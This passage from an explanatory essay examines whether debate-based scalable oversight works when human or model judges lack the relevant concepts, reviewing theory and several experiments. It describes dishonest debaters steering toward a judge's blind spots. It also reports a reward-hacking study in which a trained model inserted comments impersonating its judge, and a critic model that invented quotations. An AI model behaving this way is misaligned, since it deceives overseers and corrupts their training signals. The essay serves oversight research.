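Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, an argument counts as correct unless the opponent can show a flaw in it. This puts the burden of proof on the challenger, so a judge who can't follow an objection will let a false claim stand. If the burden fell on the debater making the claim instead, Carol would reject anything she couldn't confirm, including the true count of six as well as the false count of seven.

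This reveals the gap only if people read a rejection as "not proven" rather than "false". Developers can check by holding two debates, one in which Alice has to prove that there are six primes and another in which she has to prove that there aren't. With Carol as judge, a determined opponent can defeat both claims, so the developers learn that the debate hasn't settled the question. This method requires a second debate and loses many true answers. With Dan as judge, Alice's argument that there aren't six primes is accepted, and both debates point to the same wrong conclusion.

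The rule in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* goes further by letting Bob replace a small share of the judge's answers with his own. If he may overrule Dan on one number in sixteen, he can reject Dan's verdict on the number 15 without convincing him. A false count of seven then fails even though Dan is sure of it.

The true count of six fails as well, because Bob can use his one replacement to change any exact total. Alice can still defend a range. She can defend "between five and seven" with a judge who knows all the primes, and "between six and eight" with Dan, whose own count is seven. Both ranges contain the true count. If Dan were wrong about more numbers than Bob could overrule, the range Alice could defend might not contain the true count, and no step in the debate would reveal this.

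The same post distinguishes errors in unknown places from errors whose location people already know, which developers may be able to handle by other means. Carol can say that questions 13 and 15 are beyond her, so developers could send them to somebody else, but Dan can't tell them which questions are beyond him.

### Challenging a definition

Cross-examination lets a debater ask separate copies of the opponent what a word means. In Barnes and colleagues' version, the question and the answer may each be up to 200 characters. The debater may ask the question perhaps ten times and show the judge the most revealing answer. If the opponent won't say whether a claim is true, the debater can quote the evasion when the opponent later relies on that claim.

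Barnes and colleagues couldn't tell judges to rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Each debater had 250 characters for a whole argument, and ordinary phrases often had several reasonable meanings. The researchers thought debate might fail when a concept needs more explanation than the debate has room for, because the dishonest debater could always switch to another meaning.

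Buhl and colleagues note that judges who see only the leaf claims could miss a term that changes meaning from one subclaim to the next. Cross-examination prevents this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope future protocols will combine the two.

Cross-examination reveals inconsistency, but a wrong definition can be applied consistently. If Alice gives Dan's definition of a prime, all her copies will repeat it and her counts will add up to seven at every level, so Bob will have no contradiction to show. He can offer the correct definition, and if Dan accepts it, Dan can find out that 15 is 3 × 5. This works because the correct definition is short and Dan can divide. It would be much harder to correct a rater who misunderstands what counts as a serious methodological flaw.

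### Refusing unstable arguments

Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments, meaning ones whose conclusions still hold when their subclaims contain small errors. Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol returns no answer when a question has no such argument. Given their other assumptions, they consider it safe for all questions but useful only for those with stable arguments, so it won't be very useful if too many important questions lack them.

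Refusing unstable arguments blocks many lies that depend on one leaf, and a missing answer is at least visible. The exact count of primes up to 16 changes if the judgment about a single number changes, so a protocol that required stability would refuse to give it. Neither Carol's gap nor Dan's mistake could then produce a wrong count, but even a judge who knew all the primes would get no answer.

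Stability doesn't help when one misunderstanding affects many leaves. Suppose Alice claims that more than a third of the numbers up to 100 are prime. Only 25 are, but Dan's rule gives 46, so he would still agree with her if he changed his mind about ten of the numbers. The false claim therefore looks very stable to him.

### Testing the judge

Developers can look for mistakes like Dan's by giving judges questions with known answers. If they ask Dan about five random numbers up to 100, they have about a 70% chance of catching at least one mistake, because his rule is wrong about 21 of those 100 numbers. If they ask about five random numbers up to 16, the chance is only 31%, because 15 is the only one he gets wrong. A debater who knows this can steer every debate to that number.

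The test also requires someone who knows the answers. Irving and colleagues suggest that developers could identify good judges with independent tests or by comparing each judge with the majority. They cite psychological research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted people's belief bias. But if most judges share Dan's rule, comparing judges with the majority will count against the one who knows that 15 isn't prime.

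*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors that don't resemble human mistakes, so a judge could do well on a test built from errors in published research and still miss the errors in an AI system's work.

Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after different statements, because a debate isn't working if the judge still changes sides with each new statement at the end. This test would probably expose Carol's uncertainty, but Dan's opinion about 15 would hold steady, so he would look like the better judge.

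Repeating the debate has the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues would hold several debates about the research paper their system produces and use the paper only if it passed all of them. Like a majority vote among raters, this catches occasional mistakes, but a paper passes every debate if the judges have no concept for its flaw.

### Two ways for a check to fail

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc account for the judge's mistakes in their theory. A person reviews a claim made by one AI system, which may be lying, with no opposing debater. In each round, the reviewer asks for a detail and checks it. The claim is true or false whatever the reviewer thinks, so the reviewer, unlike the human-judgement oracle, can be wrong.

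The model needs three numbers for each round.

- *q* is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes the check when the human carries it out correctly.
- *c* is a lower limit on the probability that the human carries it out correctly.
- *a* is a lower limit on the probability that an honest AI system gives an adequate response.

The first two together limit the probability that a false claim passes the check as the human actually performs it:

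*r* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by *r* after each passed check. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

- **Soundness:** the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI system does.
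- **Completeness:** the reviewer accepts a true claim from an honest system with probability at least equal to the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds needed, if the reviewer has time for that many.

The first theorem works like a fair bet. When the claim is false, a check passes with probability at most *r*, and a pass multiplies the score by 1/*r*. The average score therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

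Suppose two laboratories each ran half of a large set of studies, and each used a single method throughout, either sound or faulty. An AI system claims that all the studies are sound. If this is false, at least half of them are faulty, so a correct check of one random study passes with probability at most 1/2, and *q* is 1/2. The table shows the effect of *c* for a 5% risk, assuming that an honest system always responds adequately.

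| *c* | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.05% |
| 0 | No number is enough | None |

More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the developers want to accept at least 80% of true claims, no number of checks can guarantee this when *c* is 0.9.

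A missing concept can affect either limit. Suppose the reviewer is told to look for the faulty method but can't recognise it. The limit *c* has to hold at every point the review can reach, including just after a faulty study is selected at random. The reviewer always gets that check wrong, so *c* is 0, even if they are right about every sound study. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for *c*. The limit must also hold when an AI system presents accurate answers in a way that makes the check harder.

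Alternatively, the reviewer may follow a checklist that covers sample size and random assignment but not the faulty method. They can carry out this check perfectly, so *c* is 1. But faulty studies always pass it, so *q* is also 1. In both cases *r* is 1, and a passed check adds no evidence.

If the reviewer knows it cannot evaluate a leaf claim, the review never accepts the claim, and the failure is visible. Zhang and colleagues stress that a rejection means only that the reviewer did not accept the claim, not that the claim is false. They suggest telling users whether a check failed, a message broke the rules or the rounds ran out.

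But a reviewer who wrongly believes they understand the method might set *q* at 1/2 and *c* at 0.9. After six passed checks, they would accept the false claim and report a risk of at most 5%. If the system supplied the details they asked for, the real probability of acceptance would be 100%. The theorem would still be correct, but its conditions would not hold. Zhang and colleagues treat the limits as inputs and don't say how to obtain them from an ordinary conversation. They add that nobody has tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

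An AI system's answers can steer what the reviewer asks next, so Zhang and colleagues' model includes some protection by reserving a fixed probability in each round for a random check. If the reviewer checks a random study half the time and follows their own suspicions otherwise, *q* rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in the example. A reviewer who makes no mistakes then needs eleven passed checks instead of five. Random checks keep the system from leading the reviewer away from the faulty studies, but the reviewer still has to recognise a faulty study when it comes up.

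Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the questioner Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. That could lower *c* or raise *q* until no length of review was enough. The simulations can't measure either limit, because the questioner chose its own challenges instead of carrying out prescribed checks.

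## Experiments with judges who lack expertise

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that competing debaters should explain flaws that a judge might miss "due to a lack of expertise, care, or time". Most experiments on debate do not separate these causes. The researchers pick a judge who does worse than the debaters, hold debates and count the correct verdicts. An increase shows that debate made up for some disadvantage, but not whether the judge lacked facts, time, skill or concepts. Only an experiment in which the judge lacks concepts gives direct evidence on whether debate can overcome a conceptual limit.

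### Judges who could not see the evidence

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 game with handwritten digits, the judge network had already learned what each digit looks like and lacked only the image's pixels, which the debaters could show it.

Later studies instead withheld a text from the judge. In the usual set-up, as *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes it, the "expert" has read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the "non-expert" judge has not. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge verified quotations from it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who guesses is right half the time under either method.

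Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people, while Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit seems to come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and coding. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these tasks offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

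A judge in the story experiments could have become an "expert" with about half an hour of reading. These experiments are good tests of whether debaters can bring the right passage to a judge's attention, but they provide almost no evidence about a judge who has read the passage and doesn't understand it.

### Facts that the judge had no way to check

Carro and colleagues looked for questions that seem to require expertise. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. The researchers recruited lay participants online and told them not to look anything up. Each participant picked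 a statement, read one debate and picked again.

The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of people. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests.

| What the participants saw | People | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate about the question they answered | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 0.028 |
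| A debate about a related question | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) | 1.0 |
| One adviser arguing for an assigned statement | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 1.0 |

The study had 507 human judges in all, but its main result comes from the 92 in the top row. After reading the debate, 19 of them corrected a wrong answer and 4 gave up a right one. This raised the number of right answers from 38 to 53, which is a real improvement, but the starting score was below the 46 expected from coin tosses. Taken alone, 53 right answers out of 92 are not clearly better than guessing, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

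In two other conditions of the study, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. When they are included, accuracy across the combined 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but the gain is ten percentage points instead of sixteen.

Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit transfers to related subtopics, but their data do not show this. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, might then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Doing better on the second question would be important because it would suggest that the judge had learned something general from the debate, rather than just the answer to one question. However, the adjusted p-value is 1.0, and even without the adjustment, chance would produce a split as uneven as 52 out of 89 about one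 time in seven. The participants also answered different questions before and after the debate, so the rise from 45 to 52 isn't a change of mind on a single question.

The argument for transfer is that the two debate groups finished with almost the same accuracy. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, which is also consistent with no transfer. Participants who began with the right general belief about the topic did slightly worse on the related question, falling from 73.2% to 70.7%.

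These judges could understand the debaters' claims but lacked the facts to check them. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater states that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other insists that nobody had built an aircraft that could fly reliably at such speeds. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, the judge here has no verified quotation to settle the disagreement and can only decide which debater is more believable.

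The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. Some are open to argument. One of the "true" statements is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

The participants could not answer "cannot tell", but they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Carro and colleagues used these ratings to see what would happen if developers discarded the less confident verdicts. In a pooled group of people who had read debates, accuracy rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85, which made up only 27.6% of the total. Confidence was therefore a useful signal, but a quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong. With a single adviser, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, but accuracy did not improve.

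Model judges varied in accuracy on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included most of the facts, so debate had little to add. Adding judges did not reliably help either. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes.

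The debaters in this study argued for statements the researchers assigned. They had not trained against these judges and could not steer towards a question the judges would get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average cases, not worst cases.

### Giving the same judge less time

Researchers can limit a model judge's time without changing what it has learned by restricting how much it writes before its verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this. It mainly studies reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

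In their experiments, one model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem of the kind set in school competitions, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and is not trained. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice alone, with the judge reading only her solution. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

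Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge approved more and more of her work. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point difference in peaks, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

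Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and keeping its visible reply under fifty words. It was the same network, so it should still have had the same concepts. Bob's criticism helped this judge, and letting Alice reply helped more. With her reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and a single criticism. Her reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

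This is what the theory predicts for a time limit, with the debaters' arguments partly replacing thinking that the judge can't do. The restriction isn't exactly like a time limit, though, since a language model that can't write out its reasoning may lose some abilities altogether. The debates also had problems that the accuracy figures don't show. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed until Alice could answer him.

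### Knowing the truth and getting the judge to see it

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues looks more like a test of understanding. They used the correct answers to train Bob on two separate tasks. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong, but made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict. So Bob could tell whether a solution was right, but had trouble conveying that to the judge.

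In ordinary debate, Bob only has to argue that Alice is wrong. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, when Alice's derivation is flawed, learning to get a judge to recognise and adopt the true solution appears considerably harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. If so, training will tend to produce critics who are better at attacking a flawed derivation than at explaining the true solution.

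They suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. A judge who lacked a concept would also respond badly to true explanations, and the experiment doesn't show which of these happened. The judge's task may also be part of the problem. The judge has to rule on Alice's final answer, which could be right by luck even if line 7 is flawed, so it may have to solve the whole problem. That loses much of the advantage of ending a debate in a small leaf claim.

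Without the length limits, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly and left very little room to teach anyone a concept.

### Judges who could check a flaw but not find it

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a weak judge better labels for a stronger model's work, since such labels could serve as training rewards. They used programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A proposer offered a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the problem and the whole solution.

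The baseline was a version of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. This score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are right.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
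|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the largest fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In these pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. This is useful in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

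A good critic might name an input for which the program gives the wrong output, or an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, so that the judge only has to work through that one case. Such a flaw resembles a witness in NP. The judges in the successful pairs were able to check a flaw but lacked the skill or patience to find it themselves.

In the two pairs without a gain, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right from wrong. The judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows better than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic claims. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the data can't show whether one of them would have been enough. Because the study had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present this rule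 as a hypothesis.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and described the result differently. They write in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps when the weak judge is above a capability threshold. If so, the threshold doesn't seem to be the share of problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gained a lot from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved about half of its programming problems and gained nothing. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that being able to check a criticism matters more than being able to solve the problem.

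Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judges' performance. The PSPACE theorem depends on a long process of narrowing down a dispute, which these experiments don't test because the benefit came from a single criticism. The tasks were also designed so that their leaf claims are easy to check.

### Questions that require an expert

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues came closer to the problem of missing concepts in their early debates about physics. The judges were not experts, and questions such as the one about the iceberg depended on concepts like displacement. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses in the debate rules, which they revised whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. They found problems such as obfuscated arguments but did not measure how much debate helps a judge who lacks a concept.

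In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on expert multiple-choice questions from three difficult collections, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed, and used two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, as judges. In debate, each strong model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the researchers' alternative, called disagreement resolution, the two strong models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers.

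| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge reads a disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always take the answer of the better strong model | 64.6% |

The analysis included only disagreements in which one of the two models was right, so picking between their answers at random would be right half the time. On average, then, these judges gained nothing from the debates beyond having only two answers to choose from, which accounts for the apparent large improvement over the judge's own 19.6%.

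Accuracy varied widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini was right in 64% or 69% of the debates about GPQA questions, depending on which strong models debated. On Humanity's Last Exam it was right in only 35% or 33%, which is worse than picking a debater at random. Either this judge found the wrong arguments more convincing on the hardest questions, or it sometimes ignored both debaters and chose a third answer.

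Disagreement resolution did better, mostly because it left the judge little to do. The two strong models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. A judge that accepts almost every answer is verifying very little, although Jiang and colleagues describe its role as verifying the consensus. They assume that the models are generally honest, and they warn of an "agreement trap" in which both settle on the wrong answer. The method therefore reduces how much a good verdict depends on the judge's understanding by relying more on the models' honesty.

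With stronger judges, debate came out slightly ahead. This fits the idea that a judge must reach some threshold before debate helps. But it doesn't show which weakness held the weaker judges back, because a small model knows fewer facts, makes more mistakes in long arguments and probably has a poorer grasp of many concepts.

### People who know that the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions in contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each participant answered one question from each field, first alone and then after talking to a language model. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when asked directly.

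The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation. The model by itself was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answers. A combined score can also mislead when it beats both the people alone and the model alone, as it did in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed. Part of the explanation seems to be that the participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which raises the score without anyone having to judge an argument.

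Half of the 192 participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. However, their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

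The cases where the model was wrong are the most relevant to leaf claims, because the judge has to resist a false answer from a usually reliable source. Each of the 192 participants had one such case, and 72 answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. Noticing a contradiction requires care but no knowledge of medicine or Lojban, so much of this success may not reflect any understanding of the subject.

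In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. More time and information do not necessarily make a judge more cautious, even when the judge lacks the background to interpret what they find.

### Separating time from concepts

To separate a time limit from a conceptual limit, an experiment has to independently vary how much time judges have and which concepts they understand. It also has to keep the leaf claims the same, because a longer claim is harder for every judge.

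The earlier example of coffee and exam marks would suit this purpose. Each leaf claim could state that a study's analysis should adjust for a particular variable, such as sleep. If the researchers invented the studies and simulated the data, they would know what caused what, and therefore whether each claim was true. Every claim could be forty words long and come with all the relevant facts. The experiment would have four steps.

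1. The researchers choose half of the judges at random and teach them when to adjust for a variable. The other judges take an equally long course on an unrelated subject.
2. All the judges classify some new examples, to confirm that the course taught the concept.
3. Each judge considers one claim for two minutes, twenty minutes or two hours, again chosen at random, without looking anything up.
4. The judge answers "true", "false" or "cannot tell" and gives a confidence rating.

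The ban on looking things up keeps extra time from turning into extra training.

| What holds the untrained judges back | What should happen as they get more time |
|---|---|
| A time limit | Errors and "cannot tell" answers both fall towards the trained judges' level |
| A conceptual limit they are aware of | Most keep answering "cannot tell" |
| A conceptual limit they are not aware of | Errors stay high, and confidence may rise |

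Recording "cannot tell" separately can distinguish the last two rows. Suppose two groups of 100 judges must answer "true" or "false". In the first, 40 know the answer and 60 have no idea, so about 30 of those 60 guess correctly. In the second, 70 are right and 30 are confidently wrong. Both groups score about 70%. If "cannot tell" were an option, the 60 guessers would use it, but the 30 confidently wrong judges would not, so their verdicts would remain silent failures.

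The researchers could then repeat the experiment with judges who first read a debate that ends in the leaf claim. If untrained judges then do as well as trained ones, the debate has made up for their not knowing the concept in that case. The researchers could give them a new claim without a debate to test whether they had learned the concept or had only followed one explanation of it. A harder version would let a dishonest debater study the judges' earlier mistakes and choose the claim.

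This would take more people than most of the experiments above. Each group needs about 150 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% correct answers. Two levels of training and three time limits make six groups, or 900 people if each judges one claim. The experiment could use fewer people if each judged several claims, provided they didn't learn from one claim to the next.

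None of the studies described here varies both factors, though others may have done so. Kenton and colleagues came closest to varying time, because they weakened a judge without retraining it. Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability, but those judges also differed in many other ways. Recchia and colleagues' participants probably lacked concepts, at least in Lojban, but the experiment didn't teach half of them the grammar for comparison. Carro and colleagues came closest to counting abstentions, by recording confidence.

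Using models as judges might make it cheaper to run the missing comparison between judges who have a concept and judges who lack it. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same material, except that one copy never sees any examples of the chosen concept, and then limit how much each copy can write before giving its verdict. They would still have to check that this copy had not learned the concept, and that people who lack the concept fail in the same way.
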